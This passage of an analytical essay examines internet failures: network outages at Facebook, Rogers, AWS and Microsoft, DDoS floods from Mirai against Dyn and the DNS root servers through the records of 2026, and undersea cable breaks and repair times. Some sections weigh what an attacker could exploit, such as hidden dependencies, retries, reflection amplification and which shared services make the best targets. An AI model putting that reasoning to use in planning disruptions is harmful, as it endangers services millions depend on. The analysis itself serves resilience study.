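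The outage is easy to misread, partly because routes disappear from other networks' tables in the same way whether an intruder or an employee withdraws them. On the day of the outage, Krebs on Security could report only that the change must have come from inside the company, and Madory thought a mistake was possible but couldn't rule out a hack.

Experts disagreed about how much to blame Facebook. Fred Cohen, a security researcher, called the company negligent, arguing that no single act should have such large consequences. Bill Woodcock, who runs Packet Clearing House, commented under the Krebs on Security article that large networks now depend on automation that lets a few senior engineers manage thousands of routers. If he's right, the automation that made the mistake so damaging also makes a network of that size affordable to run.

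### Rogers, July 2022

Nine months later, a mistake at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies, did more serious harm. Rogers was in the sixth stage of a seven-stage upgrade to its core network, which carried both mobile and fixed-line traffic. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, describes what went wrong.

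At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff cleaning up router configurations deleted a filter that limited which routes passed into the core. Without it, the core routers received the full tables of internet routes, ran out of memory and processing power, and crashed. All of them were down by 4:58. Rogers hadn't limited the number of routes the routers would accept. Such a limit would have prevented the crash.

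Rogers originally rated the upgrade as high risk. Because earlier stages had succeeded, its risk algorithm lowered the rating for this change to "low", so staff didn't have to test it in a laboratory or get approval from more senior people.

More than 12 million customers lost service, and it took about 26 hours to restore it fully. Electronic payments failed, and many people couldn't call 911. A phone normally searches for another network when its own disappears, but Rogers's radio masts were still working, so many phones stayed connected to a network that couldn't complete their calls.

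The repair ran into some of the same problems as Facebook's. The network that Rogers used to manage its equipment ran over the core that had failed. Staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet connections, so nearly five hours into the outage the company began sending competitors' SIM cards to remote sites. Engineers couldn't read the routers' error logs at first, and because Rogers had made several changes that night, they started by investigating the wrong one. They took about 14 hours to find the cause. Early that morning, the chief technology officer had warned two competitors about possible cyberattacks.

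Rogers has since added limits on incoming routes and built a separate management network. The CRTC's *General Information*, the regulator's public file on the outage, includes a July 2026 letter in which Rogers says it had carried out all the recommended measures by July 2025.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in the company's Northern Virginia region, in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a flaw in the software that keeps DynamoDB's DNS records up to date, which caused the failure without anyone giving a wrong command.

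One program wrote plans listing the servers that DynamoDB's name should point to, and three copies of a second program put those plans into DNS. The fault depended on an unlucky sequence:

1. One of the three copies fell far behind while applying an old plan.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting outdated ones.
3. The slow copy overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked that its plan was current, but only before the delay.
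4. The second copy deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use.

DynamoDB's domain name now had no addresses, and the software couldn't repair its DNS record. Engineers found the problem in 50 minutes and restored the record in less than three hours, after getting some key internal tools working again.

The rest of the recovery took almost 12 hours. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but customers couldn't start new ones. The system that managed the physical servers had lost its records of which ones it controlled. It tried to renew all the records at once, and the attempts took so long that they timed out and had to start again. Amazon had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited new work and restarted parts of the system by trial and error. Backlogs then caused faults in other services. The whole disruption lasted 14 and a half hours by Amazon's count.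 ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) puts it at over 15 hours and lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected.

### Microsoft, November 2026

The biggest cloud outage of 2026 lasted longer than Facebook's but affected fewer people. It began at 17:35 UTC on 12 November and cut off email for millions of users, according to *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (Madory, 2026). *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure* (Kehoe, 2026) counts more than 90 countries and territories with at least 1,000 user reports each.

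Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden Windows defect that made the gateway servers for its Exchange email service stop responding under heavy load. Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, reports that the software change containing it had been rolling out since July. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic. On 12 November, maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had recently moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak.

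When servers froze, an automatic system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze as well. More than 80 percent of the servers stopped responding. Users' devices also kept trying to reconnect, and CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports that connection attempts rose to as much as 68 percent above the expected level. Servers that recovered risked being overwhelmed again. Researchers call this a metastable failure, one that sustains itself after the original trigger is gone. Traffic began to recover after nearly 18 hours, and Microsoft's preliminary review put the disruption at nearly 24 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026).

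Unlike Facebook, Microsoft remained reachable throughout, and it found no evidence of an attack. A smaller outage at Cloudflare in February 2026 had a mechanism closer to Facebook's. Tuber and Trumic explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that a change to the company's address management withdrew customers' routes by mistake. About 1,100 prefixes disappeared, and the disruption lasted six hours.

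*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. One exception is a series of drone strikes in March that damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attackers disrupted a large provider without entering its network, but only in one region.

### What an attacker could learn from these failures

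Some of the worst damage came from dependencies that the operators had overlooked. For about an hour and a half during the Amazon outage, customers of its Redshift data service in every region couldn't run queries with one common type of login, because Redshift checked those users against a system in Northern Virginia. An attacker who knew about a dependency like this could do damage far beyond the system they attacked. But the companies' own engineers had missed these dependencies, and outsiders usually know much less about a network than the people who run it. Operators also tend to remove a weakness once an outage exposes it.

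Repair tools that depend on the broken network affect the length of an outage more than its size. An attack that also locks out the engineers could extend a repair from minutes to many hours. Xona Partners recommends a separate management network, backup connections from other companies, and spare SIM cards for critical staff. An attacker would then have to disable several networks to get the same effect.

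Retries could help an attacker too. In the Amazon and Microsoft cases, load created by the initial failure prolonged the outages for hours, so a short attack could in principle cause a long outage. Operators can limit this by letting users back gradually, as Rogers did in 2022 after learning from an outage the year before.

An outage can also make systems easier to penetrate. When Cloudflare failed on 18 November 2025, some customers temporarily routed their visitors around it to keep their websites available. Security experts warned that this may have exposed organisations that relied on Cloudflare to block malicious traffic (Krebs on Security, 2025).

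Facebook, Rogers, Amazon and Microsoft all recovered within about a day. Their equipment was intact and nobody was working against the repairs. A determined attacker could strike again as soon as service returned, which might prolong an outage considerably. But if the attacker were outside the network, the engineers would usually keep the access that Facebook and Rogers had lost. For example, YouTube's staff could answer the false route in 2008 because they still controlled their own routers.

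## Floods of traffic, from the attacks on Dyn and the DNS root servers to the records of 2026

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send traffic or requests to one victim at once, so its ordinary users can't get through. The attacker only needs to send more traffic than the victim can handle, and people who can't produce that much themselves can rent it. The attack doesn't require a BGP connection, as route hijacking does, or an engineer's mistake.

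### Filling a link, exhausting a server, reflecting traffic

The simplest flood fills the victim's connection to the internet. When more packets arrive than a link can carry, the router in front of it holds some of them in a queue. Once the queue is full it drops the rest, whether they come from attackers or customers. Suppose 500,000 devices each send 60 megabits per second (Mbps):

500,000 × 60 Mbps = 30,000,000 Mbps = 30 terabits per second (Tbps)

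That is 300 times the capacity of a link that carries 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). If the router drops packets at random, about one in 300 gets through. At ten times the link's capacity, about 90 percent of packets are lost, and at twice the capacity, 50 percent. A filter on the victim's own server is little use, because customers' packets are lost before they reach it. Somebody with much larger links has to remove the attack traffic further upstream.

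A flood can also exhaust a server while its link still has room. In a SYN flood, the attacker sends a stream of requests to open a connection and never completes any of them. The server sets aside a little memory for each one until it has none left for real visitors. Other floods request web pages that take a lot of computing to produce. *Attacks on Demand* (2026), a half-yearly report from NETSCOUT, which sells network monitoring and DDoS protection, warns that extra bandwidth won't save a service that fails this way.

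In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small queries to other people's servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, so the servers send their replies to the victim. The replies can be much bigger than the queries. Cloudflare (2026) reports that for CLDAP, a protocol for looking things up in company directories, they are tens to hundreds of times the size. At a factor of 50, 2 Gbps of queries become 100 Gbps of replies. Networks could stop this by dropping outgoing packets with forged addresses, but many don't, because they would be paying for filters that benefit others.

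The attacker does not break into the victim's machines or the servers that reflect the traffic. But somebody has usually broken into the devices in a botnet, so a botnet flood disrupts one victim by relying on the penetration of many other machines. Those machines can be the worst-protected on the internet, and the victim's own security doesn't affect how easy they are to break into.

### Mirai

Mirai was malicious software that made a botnet out of home routers, security cameras and video recorders. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes how each infected device contacted random internet addresses to find other devices that accepted remote logins, then tried usernames and passwords from a list of 62 pairs. Many owners had never changed the factory-set passwords. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, settled at 200,000 to 300,000,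 and later peaked at about 600,000.

On 21 September 2016 the Mirai botnet hit the Krebs on Security website with 623 Gbps of traffic. The site had been attacked 269 times since 2012, and this attack was 35 times the average size. Nine days later Mirai's source code appeared on a public forum, and rival groups began running their own versions. Some of these groups attacked each other, and 47 of the 484 servers that issued commands to Mirai botnets were targets of Mirai attacks.

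Antonakakis and colleagues ran a program that imitated an infected device and recorded the commands it received. They counted 15,194 attacks in five months. About a third of the attacks aimed to fill links, a third to exhaust connection tables, and a third to overload applications. Only 2.8 percent used reflection to multiply their traffic, apparently because the operators had hundreds of thousands of devices and little need for it.

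### Dyn, October 2016

Dyn was a company in New Hampshire that ran DNS servers for other businesses, including Twitter, Netflix and PayPal. On 21 October 2016 a Mirai botnet flooded Dyn's servers. The sequence, in UTC, was as follows:

- 11:10. Traffic rises in Asia, South America, Eastern Europe and the western United States, then shifts abruptly to Dyn's sites in the eastern United States.
- 13:20. Dyn has its defences fully in place, and the attack subsides.
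- 15:50. A second attack begins, spread more widely around the world.
- 17:00. Dyn has largely recovered, though some effects last until about 20:30.
- 22:17. The botnet receives an order for a ten-hour attack on Dyn and PlayStation addresses.

The times up to 20:30 come from Dyn (2016), and the last one comes from the commands that Antonakakis and colleagues recorded. Dyn reports that smaller attacks followed over the next hours and days, and that none of them affected customers.

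The websites' own servers were working throughout, but a user's phone couldn't find them because the resolver couldn't get an answer from Dyn. Resolvers may store, or cache, each answer for a set period called its time to live. According to *When the Dike Breaks* (Moura, Heidemann and colleagues, 2018), the websites that disappeared had set this to only two to five minutes. They did so to be able to steer visitors quickly from one group of servers to another, but it also meant that the stored addresses expired a few minutes after Dyn stopped answering.

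Accounts of how widely the service failed differ a little. In *Dyn Statement on 10/21/2016 DDoS Attack*, York (2016), Dyn's chief strategy officer, insisted to worried customers that there was never a system-wide outage, and that people on the West Coast could still reach the sites during the first attack. Kephart, in *The DDoS Attack on Dyn's DNS Infrastructure*, measured the attack from outside and found that at its height about 75 percent of the observation points around the world had queries that went unanswered. Both can be true, since a resolver that gets no answer tries again and may succeed, but Kephart's measurements suggest a more severe failure than York's statement does.

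Resolvers that couldn't refresh their stored answers added to the flood by retrying, sending Dyn 10 to 20 times the normal volume of queries. These genuine queries looked much like the attack. The day after, York wrote that tens of millions of addresses were involved. A few days later, Dyn revised this to at most 100,000 malicious devices, with the retries accounting for much of the difference. Press reports put the peak at 1.2 Tbps, which Dyn couldn't confirm.

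Dyn probably wasn't the main target. Antonakakis and colleagues found that all the addresses under attack belonged to name servers for Sony's PlayStation Network, some of which Dyn ran. The same botnet also attacked Xbox Live and other gaming services that day. Four years later, one of the attackers, who was a juvenile at the time of the attack, pleaded guilty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016*, the group had wanted to take the PlayStation Network offline. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in revenue. More than 14,000 domains stopped using Dyn's service after the attack, according to CIO Dive.

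A small group with a botnet of cameras and recorders made some of the world's best-known websites unreachable or unreliable for several hours, without entering their networks and apparently without meaning to. The attack affected so many websites because they relied on the same DNS company. A flood of the same size against Twitter's own servers would presumably have affected only Twitter.

### The root servers, November and December 2015

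Eleven months earlier, somebody had flooded the DNS root servers, which everyone relies on, and hardly anyone noticed. The 13 servers are named with the letters A to M. Most of them received a flood of queries for 160 minutes on 30 November 2015 and for another 60 minutes on 1 December. Moura, Schmidt and colleagues (2016) reconstructed both events in *Anycast vs. DDoS*, mainly from the records of about 9,000 small measuring devices in homes and offices that query every root server every few minutes.

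At its peak, the flood brought about 5 million queries per second to a single letter, more than 100 times the normal load. If all ten letters under attack had received the same amount, the total would have been about 35 Gbps. Moura and colleagues think the true figure was between half that and the full amount. All the queries on a given day were for the same name, and most sender addresses were forged. Nobody has established the motive, but Moura and colleagues consider a direct attack on the root, a diversion, and a bug in software aimed at someone else.

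The letters fared very differently:

- D, L and M weren't attacked.
- B, which had only one site, suffered most. H, with one main site and one backup, came next.
- A answered every ordinary query throughout, and J lost only a few.
- Among the rest, losses were generally smaller for letters with more sites. The number of sites explained 87 percent of the variation in how far a letter's service fell.

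### How anycast divides a flood

Most of the letters used anycast, which means that many sites announce the same address prefix through BGP. Routers choose among these routes as they would among any others, so each user reaches the copy of the server that is nearest in routing terms. Attacking devices do too, so a flood from many countries splits up among many sites. A flood from one region lands mostly on the sites that serve that region, and users elsewhere may not notice it.

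The operator of an overloaded site can leave it running, in which case its users suffer but the attack traffic stays there. Or the operator can withdraw some of its routes, which sends users and attackers together to another site. Moura and colleagues work through an example with three sites and four clients. Two of the clients are nearest to the same small site, and each of them shares a network with an attacker, so client and attacker can only move together. Another client uses a second small site, and the last one uses a large site. If the small sites have a capacity of 1 and the large one a capacity of 10, the reasoning gives these results:

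| Traffic from each attacker | Best response | Clients served |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Do nothing | 4 |
| 0.8 | Move one attacker's network to the second small site | 4 |
| 4 | Withdraw both small sites and use only the large one | 4 |
| 8 | Move one attacker's network to the large site | 3 |
| 12 | Do nothing and give up the first small site | 2 |

An operator would need to know the volume and origin of the attack traffic to pick the right row. In a real attack, the operator can't measure traffic beyond the site's capacity, and forged addresses hide where the attack traffic comes from. Moura and colleagues conclude that leaving the routes alone is a good default.

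Both things happened in 2015, though not always by choice, since an overloaded router can also lose its BGP connections by itself. Some of the measuring devices at K's London site stayed attached and got only an occasional reply. Most of those that moved went to Amsterdam, which stayed up, but its typical response time rose from 30 milliseconds to one second on the first day and almost two on the second.

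The flood also disrupted servers that were not targets. Two sites serving .nl, the Dutch country domain, were near root servers and received almost no queries during either event, presumably because they shared a link or a building with a target. Other .nl servers took over.

### Why users noticed so little

The root operators knew of no errors visible to users. A resolver needs a root server only to find the name servers for a top-level domain such as .org or .com, and it may keep that answer for one to six days. Almost every resolver already had the answers for the popular top-level domains. A resolver that got no reply from one letter could try another. L wasn't under attack, yet it received queries from 6 to 13 times as many addresses as usual, which suggests that many resolvers did this.

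Whether the root can withstand an attack therefore depends on some letters surviving, and on the attack being short compared with the time resolvers store the root's records. The attack of two hours and 40 minutes was far too short to outlast those records. If all 12 operators switched their servers off under an order, no letter would be left to refill the resolvers' stores.

The attack on the root servers was also much smaller than the attack on Dyn, if the reports of 1.2 Tbps for Dyn were roughly right. Because the two defences didn't face the same attack, isolating the effect of caching required an experiment.

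### How many lookups succeed when most packets are lost

In 2018, Moura, Heidemann and colleagues set up their own domain with two DNS servers in Frankfurt, and had the same kind of measuring devices look up names in it every ten minutes. They counted each pairing of a device and a resolver it used as one observation point, for a total of about 15,000. After an hour of normal service, they imitated a flood by discarding incoming queries at random for an hour. They varied the share of queries they discarded and how long resolvers could store answers.

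| Queries lost | Storage time | Lookups that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 4.8% |
| 50% | 30 minutes | 8.5% |
| 75% | 30 minutes | 19.0% |
| 90% | 30 minutes | 40.3% |
| 90% | 1 minute | about 63% |
| 100% | 1 hour | about 50% at first, 97% an hour later |

Users would hardly have noticed the loss of half of all queries. When 90 percent were lost, which takes a flood of about ten times the server's capacity, most lookups still worked for the entire hour if resolvers could store answers for 30 minutes. A resolver whose stored answer had expired kept trying until one query got through, and could then give the new answer to all its users for another 30 minutes.

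Retrying is effective because each attempt is another chance to get through. If a fraction *p* of queries is lost, a resolver needs 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average to get one through, which is 4 at 75 percent loss and 10 at 90 percent. Common resolver software tries about seven times before giving up. At 90 percent loss, the chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent. The success rate in the experiment with one-minute storage was somewhat lower, probably in part because the measuring devices waited only five seconds for an answer.

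When no queries got through, retries were useless and users depended on answers that resolvers had already cached. In the 100 percent experiment, most resolvers had cached their answers an hour before the attack, so those answers were about to expire when it began. Operators can't choose when an attack starts, so they can't count on the full caching time. Caching also worked less well than you would expect from the DNS standards. About 30 percent of clients got no benefit from it, partly because large resolvers consist of many machines that don't share their cached answers.

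The retries added to the load on the server under attack. Legitimate queries rose to about 3.5 times normal at 75 percent loss and 8.2 times at 90 percent, close to the 10 to 20 times that Dyn reported. The extra traffic is small compared with the flood, since operators normally build DNS servers with spare capacity, but it makes the attack traffic harder to identify.

Real users could do a bit better or worse than the table suggests. The test names were obscure, and a resolver is more likely to have a popular name stored. On the other hand, the experiment simulated lost packets without the delays of a congested link, and the measuring devices are concentrated in Europe. The broad pattern fits the two real attacks well. The root resembled the 50 percent case with a very long storage time, while Dyn's customers, whose storage times were two to five minutes, were much nearer the bottom of the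 table.

Moura and colleagues suggest that websites consider storage times of about 30 minutes. Many sites have a good reason to use shorter ones, because they can then move visitors away from a failing data centre within minutes. But a short storage time also leaves a site exposed if its DNS provider goes down. Facebook, which used a storage time of five minutes in 2021, made the same trade-off.

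### The records of 2025 and 2026

Attacks have grown far larger since the floods of 2015 and 2016. In May 2025 the largest attack Cloudflare had seen reached 7.3 Tbps. The Hacker News' *Record 29.7 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2025) reports one four times that size, which lasted 69 seconds. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* (2026) then reported an attack of 31.4 Tbps, roughly 900 times the size of the flood on the root servers. Antipov says it lasted 35 seconds. Neither of Cloudflare's two later reports on 2026 announces a larger attack.

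The attack came from a botnet called Aisuru, or Aisuru-Kimwolf, which its operators rent out. Cloudflare (2025) estimated that it had between one and four million devices. If all of them had taken part in the record attack, each would have needed to send only 8 to 31 Mbps, which many home connections can manage. NETSCOUT saw attacks of about the same size. Its *How Botnet-Driven DDoS Attacks Evolved in 2H 2025* (2026) mentions a peak of 30 Tbps and calls the attacks demonstrations, so they may have been meant as advertising.

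Cloudflare and NETSCOUT both sell protection against DDoS attacks and gain from making the threat look large. Each counts only the attacks that its own systems detect, by its own method. For the first half of 2026, Cloudflare reports 23.2 million network-layer attacks, meaning floods of packets rather than of web requests, and NETSCOUT reports 9.1 million DDoS attacks in total. I put little weight on either total. The trend in very large attacks is more convincing, because both companies found a steep rise. NETSCOUT's count of attacks above 1 Tbps or a billion packets per second grew by 1,286 percent in a year.

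Cloudflare's counts of attacks above 1 Tbps show how uneven 2026 was:

- January to March: 130
- April to June: 805
- July to September: 251

Most attacks are much smaller than these. Cloudflare (2026) found that 98 percent of network-layer attacks in the third quarter stayed under 1 Gbps and 96 percent ended within ten minutes. The longest attack from a Mirai-type botnet, however, ran for 49.7 hours, from 19 to 21 August.

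The companies disagree about which kind of attack is growing. NETSCOUT found that attacks sent directly from the attacking devices made up 64.4 percent of the total in the first half of 2026, and that their share had risen for the third half-year in a row. Cloudflare wrote that attacks had shifted from botnets to reflection. The disagreement is partly about labels. Much of the shift Cloudflare describes is a rise in DNS floods, from 25.7 percent of attacks in the first quarter to 40.0 percent in the second, but Cloudflare defines a DNS flood as a botnet sending queries directly to the victim's DNS servers. Reflection through CLDAP did surge in the spring, but by the third quarter it had fallen to 0.05 percent of attacks.

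### Police action

In early 2026, the authorities dismantled four of the largest botnets, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. In a separate action in that period, Operation PowerOFF, they also went after services that sell attacks to the public. According to Cloudflare, the operation involved 21 countries, took down 53 domains, targeted more than 75,000 users and led to four arrests.

Cloudflare suggests, without claiming to know, that the action against the botnets may explain the fall in very large attacks in the third quarter. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Antipov (2026), in *Каждые 0,44 секунды новая атака. Cloudflare раскрыла масштабы DDoS-эпидемии* ("A new attack every 0.44 seconds"), dates the operation to March, and very large attacks were about six times as common in the three months after it as in January to March. Perhaps other groups took over the infected devices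 and delayed the effect, or the fall had another cause.

New botnets such as Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot have appeared since. Seizing the servers that control a botnet doesn't repair the cameras and routers in it. Those devices often have no automatic updates and no way to warn their owners, who may not notice anything wrong, so the next group that finds them can use them again. Cloudflare stopped three times as many attacks in the third quarter as it had a year earlier. On this evidence, police action may reduce the largest attacks for a while, but it has done little about the small ones that make up nearly all of the total.

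### Attack size and defenders' capacity

Cloudflare says its network has a capacity of 500 Tbps across more than 330 cities. The record attack would have used about 6 percent of that. Together, the attack packets it filtered between July and September averaged about 270 Gbps, or roughly one two-thousandth of its capacity.

The comparison makes the defender look somewhat stronger than it is, because the 500 Tbps is a total and a flood arrives wherever the attacking devices are. An even split would give each city about 1.5 Tbps, though real cities must vary a great deal. If a botnet had most of its devices in one country, it could overload the sites there while the rest of the network was nearly idle, as happened to K's London site in 2015. The network also has to carry its customers' normal traffic. Still, to match the company's total, an attacker would need a flood about 16 times the largest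 ever disclosed, coming from all over the world.

A large defender works much like the anycast root servers. It announces its customers' addresses, or its own addresses in their place, from all its sites, which splits the flood among them. Each site then filters out the attack packets and passes the rest to the customer. The filtering has to be automatic, because a 35-second attack is over before anyone has read the alert. In 2016 Dyn's engineers needed more than two hours to fully deploy their defences against the first attack, but much less time against the second, when they could extend what they had already built.

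NETSCOUT's *Unmasking the Swarm* (2026) lists outgoing attack traffic of more than 1 Tbps from internet providers' own customers. A flood of that size may well congest the provider's network on its way out, even if the victim is unharmed. Providers therefore have a selfish reason to disconnect infected devices, which they never had for filtering forged addresses. More than 800 networks now take a free feed from Cloudflare that lists attacking addresses among their customers.

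### Who a flood can still silence

By Cloudflare's rough estimate, an attack of about 100 Mbps can overwhelm a single website or server, 100 Gbps can take most unprotected data centres offline, and more than 1 Tbps strains even major internet infrastructure. The company has an interest in these figures too, but they are consistent with the fact that a server on a 1 Gbps connection can't survive a 10 Gbps flood. Gigabit attacks were selling for a few dollars as early as 2016.

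An unprotected victim is therefore still easy to knock offline, and it stays offline for as long as the attack continues. Moura and colleagues write that some attacks last for weeks, and cite a January 2016 news report about the hosting company Linode, headlined "Back at last after ten days of hell". Mirai botnets attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, 616 times between October 2016 and February 2017. Some press reports said the attacks took most of Liberia offline, but others questioned this, and Antonakakis and colleagues had no data on it.

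A victim can end such an attack by moving behind a larger network, if it can pay for the protection or get it for free. Krebs on Security did this in 2016, when Google took over its protection. The move takes hours or days if nobody has prepared for it. The victim then depends on the defender, as Cloudflare's customers found when Cloudflare failed in November 2025.

One of today's record floods would probably cause a well-protected victim seconds or minutes of trouble in some places. Cloudflare warns that even a short burst can cause routing problems and failures in connected systems that take hours or days to fix. That's plausible given what retries did at Microsoft and Amazon, but Cloudflare gives no example, and its reports on 2026 name no victim that a flood kept offline. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because a company that sells protection mostly counts the attacks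 it stopped, and its figures leave out victims who use a smaller provider or have no protection.

The most promising target for an attacker is probably still something like Dyn, a shared service with many customers and less capacity than the very largest networks. In late 2016 an attack on Dyn took well-known websites offline for a few hours. A botnet 20 times as large could do the same today to a company that hadn't grown since then. Keeping the company offline for days would be harder, because defenders learn from every attack which addresses are sending the traffic and what the packets look like. The third wave of attacks on Dyn, which used the same botnet on the same day, failed.

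## Cuts to undersea cables

A ship's anchor can break an undersea cable, and the repair usually takes weeks, far longer than engineers need to get a false route withdrawn or filter out a flood of traffic. But most internet users never notice when a cable breaks. The effect depends mainly on how many other cables serve the same place and how soon a repair ship can arrive.

### What a cable carries and how it breaks

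An undersea communications cable is no thicker than a garden hose. Hair-thin glass fibres in the middle carry data as pulses of light. A metal conductor, a layer of insulation and often steel armour surround the fibres. The conductor supplies electricity to amplifiers along the route. According to Ipregistry's *Two Cables, One Weekend*, the two Indigo cables, which meet at Perth in Western Australia, each have only two pairs of fibres and a design capacity of about 36 Tbps. Each cable's capacity is slightly more than the largest flood of traffic Cloudflare has reported.

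If an anchor or a fishing net breaks the fibres, the traffic stops. If it only tears the insulation, seawater reaches the conductor and causes a short circuit known as a shunt fault. The fibres may keep working, but the cable still needs repair.

*Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), which represents cable owners and repair companies, reports 150 to 200 undersea cable faults a year. It attributes 70 to 80 percent of them to accidental human activity, mainly fishing and anchors. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, reports about 200 faults a year and attributes more than 80 percent to fishing and anchoring. Earthquakes, storms, strong currents and equipment failures cause most of the remaining faults.

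Damage is most common in water less than 300 metres deep, where ships anchor and trawl. The yearly number of faults has held steady while total cable length grew from 1 million kilometres in 2014 to about 1.7 million in 2025, so the rate per kilometre has fallen by about 40 percent. The ICPC attributes the drop to better burial and more careful choice of routes.

### Finding and repairing a fault

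Engineers on shore find a broken fibre by sending a pulse of light into it and timing the echo from the break. Light travels through glass at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second. If the echo returns after *t* seconds, the break is 200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres away, because the light has gone there and back. The Australia Singapore Cable broke on 4 September 2026 about 615 km from its Singapore landing station. An echo from there takes 2 × 615 / 200,000 seconds, or about six milliseconds. Shunt faults are harder to find, and engineers may be unable to locate one to within a kilometre.

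ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) gives typical times for each stage of a repair:

1. Locating the fault from shore takes one to three days.
2. Booking a ship, loading spare cable and getting permits takes three to five days, or much longer if a permit is slow.
3. Sailing to the fault takes two to five days, and more than ten in remote regions.
4. Finding the cable on the seabed, lifting it and cutting out the damaged part takes a few hours in easy shallow water and several days in deep water or after an earthquake.
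5. Splicing in new cable takes one to three days. The ship has to stay still for 24 hours or more for each joint, so the crew needs calm weather.
6. Lowering the cable and burying it takes one or two days.
7. Final tests usually take less than a day.

A full repair takes one to three weeks if nothing goes wrong. *Ship happens*, by the Australian company Vocus, describes one that took longer. In January 2025 two of Vocus' cables broke about an hour apart off Australia's north-west coast, and the company suspects that a single ship dragged its anchor across both. The repair ship was in Fiji and had to sail more than 7,000 km. Its crew found both ends of one cable within 43 metres of the predicted position, but then a cyclone forced them to leave for three days. The first cable returned to service a month after the break.

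Much of the delay comes before a ship starts work. According to ITU, the average wait rose from less than 20 days in 2012 to more than 50 days in 2024, although the number of repairs and the number of ships hardly changed. ITU mainly blames permits. *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem* (2026), by the Bulgarian network company Sofia Connect, gives other figures from the same ITU report. Across 3,053 repairs in 140 countries, the median wait was 8.0 days and the mean was 22.7. A minority of very long waits raised the mean, but it is still well below 50 days, presumably because it covers a different period or set of repairs. Ships reached faults fastest in South Africa, after 1.95 days, and the United Kingdom, after 3.66. Both countries authorise repair ships in advance.

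*Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) counts about 22 ships equipped to repair undersea cables. Sofia Connect counts about 70 capable ships, but only 20 to 25 of them are dedicated to repairs or under long-term charter. At 150 to 200 faults a year, 22 ships would average seven to nine repairs each, which is manageable in normal times. But the ships are unevenly spread. Africa has one permanent repair ship, in Cape Town, more than ten days' sailing from the north of the continent. A new repair ship costs $100 million to $150 million.

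### Places with few cables

In January 2022 a volcanic eruption and the underwater landslide it caused broke Tonga's only international cable. The country was almost entirely offline for weeks because it is remote, few ships were available and conditions near the volcano were dangerous. Nikolich and Gallo put its isolation at five weeks. Full restoration, including the cable between Tonga's islands, took almost 18 months.

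A second cable doesn't help much if the same hazards threaten both. The Matsu Islands, which Taiwan governs, lie close to the Chinese coast. Their two cables to Taiwan's main island run through shallow, busy water. CircleID's *Submarine Cable Resilience Faces Growing Threats From Aging Fleets and Concentrated Ownership* reports 27 cuts to these cables between 2018 and 2022. In February 2023 both failed. Tong (2026), in *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan*, reports that residents struggled to book medical appointments, businesses lost online orders and hotel reservations, and some people bought Chinese SIM cards and looked for a signal near the shore.

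Four cables failed at once off Côte d'Ivoire on 14 March 2024, probably because the seabed moved. Côte d'Ivoire lost most of its international connectivity, and people in about a dozen countries had trouble with banking, phone and internet services. Operators moved traffic to cables on other routes over the next few days, but the repairs took weeks.

A smaller failure in the region had much less effect. On 29 October 2026, the West Africa Cable System failed between the two Congos. Telecompaper's *WACS subsea cable completes repairs after 29 October disruption* reports that Congo Telecom's backup routes kept its customers connected until the cable returned to service on 16 November.

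### Places with many cables

About 16 cables carry roughly 99 percent of Australia's international traffic, according to *When cable faults raise security concerns* (2026), a brief from the Australian defence think tank ASPI. On the weekend of 8 and 9 August 2026, two of them, Indigo West and Indigo Central, developed shunt faults off Perth. Indigo West links Perth to Indonesia and Singapore, and Indigo Central links it to eastern Australia. Together they have a design capacity of about 72 Tbps.

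Few Australians noticed, because traffic moved to other cables. A round trip takes about one millisecond per 100 km of cable, so it takes at least 46 milliseconds between Perth and Singapore on the 4,600 km Indigo West. *Update on routes to Singapore and Southeast Asia* (Gemmell, 2025) reports measurements of 46 to 47 milliseconds on the direct route. The Australia Singapore Cable is about as long, so switching to it barely changed the delay.

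On 4 September, the Australia Singapore Cable broke too. iTnews' *Vocus hit by Australia Singapore Cable break* cites network engineers who saw traffic crossing to Australia's east coast and continuing through Japan or the United States. Even in straight lines, a path from Perth through Sydney and Tokyo to Singapore is about 16,000 km, which means a delay of at least 160 milliseconds, more than three times the usual. People would notice it in a video call or a game, but email and most web pages would work nearly as well as before.

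Mok (2026), in *Major Cable Breaks Between Perth and Singapore Reported in Indonesian Waters*, explains that engineers would have to power down the whole Australia Singapore Cable to repair it. Its owner, Vocus, therefore agreed that Indigo West should be repaired first so that it could take over the traffic. As of mid-September, Indigo West was due back on 24 October, 11 weeks after it failed, and the Australia Singapore Cable on 4 November, almost 9 weeks after it failed. A previous estimate for Indigo West was early September.

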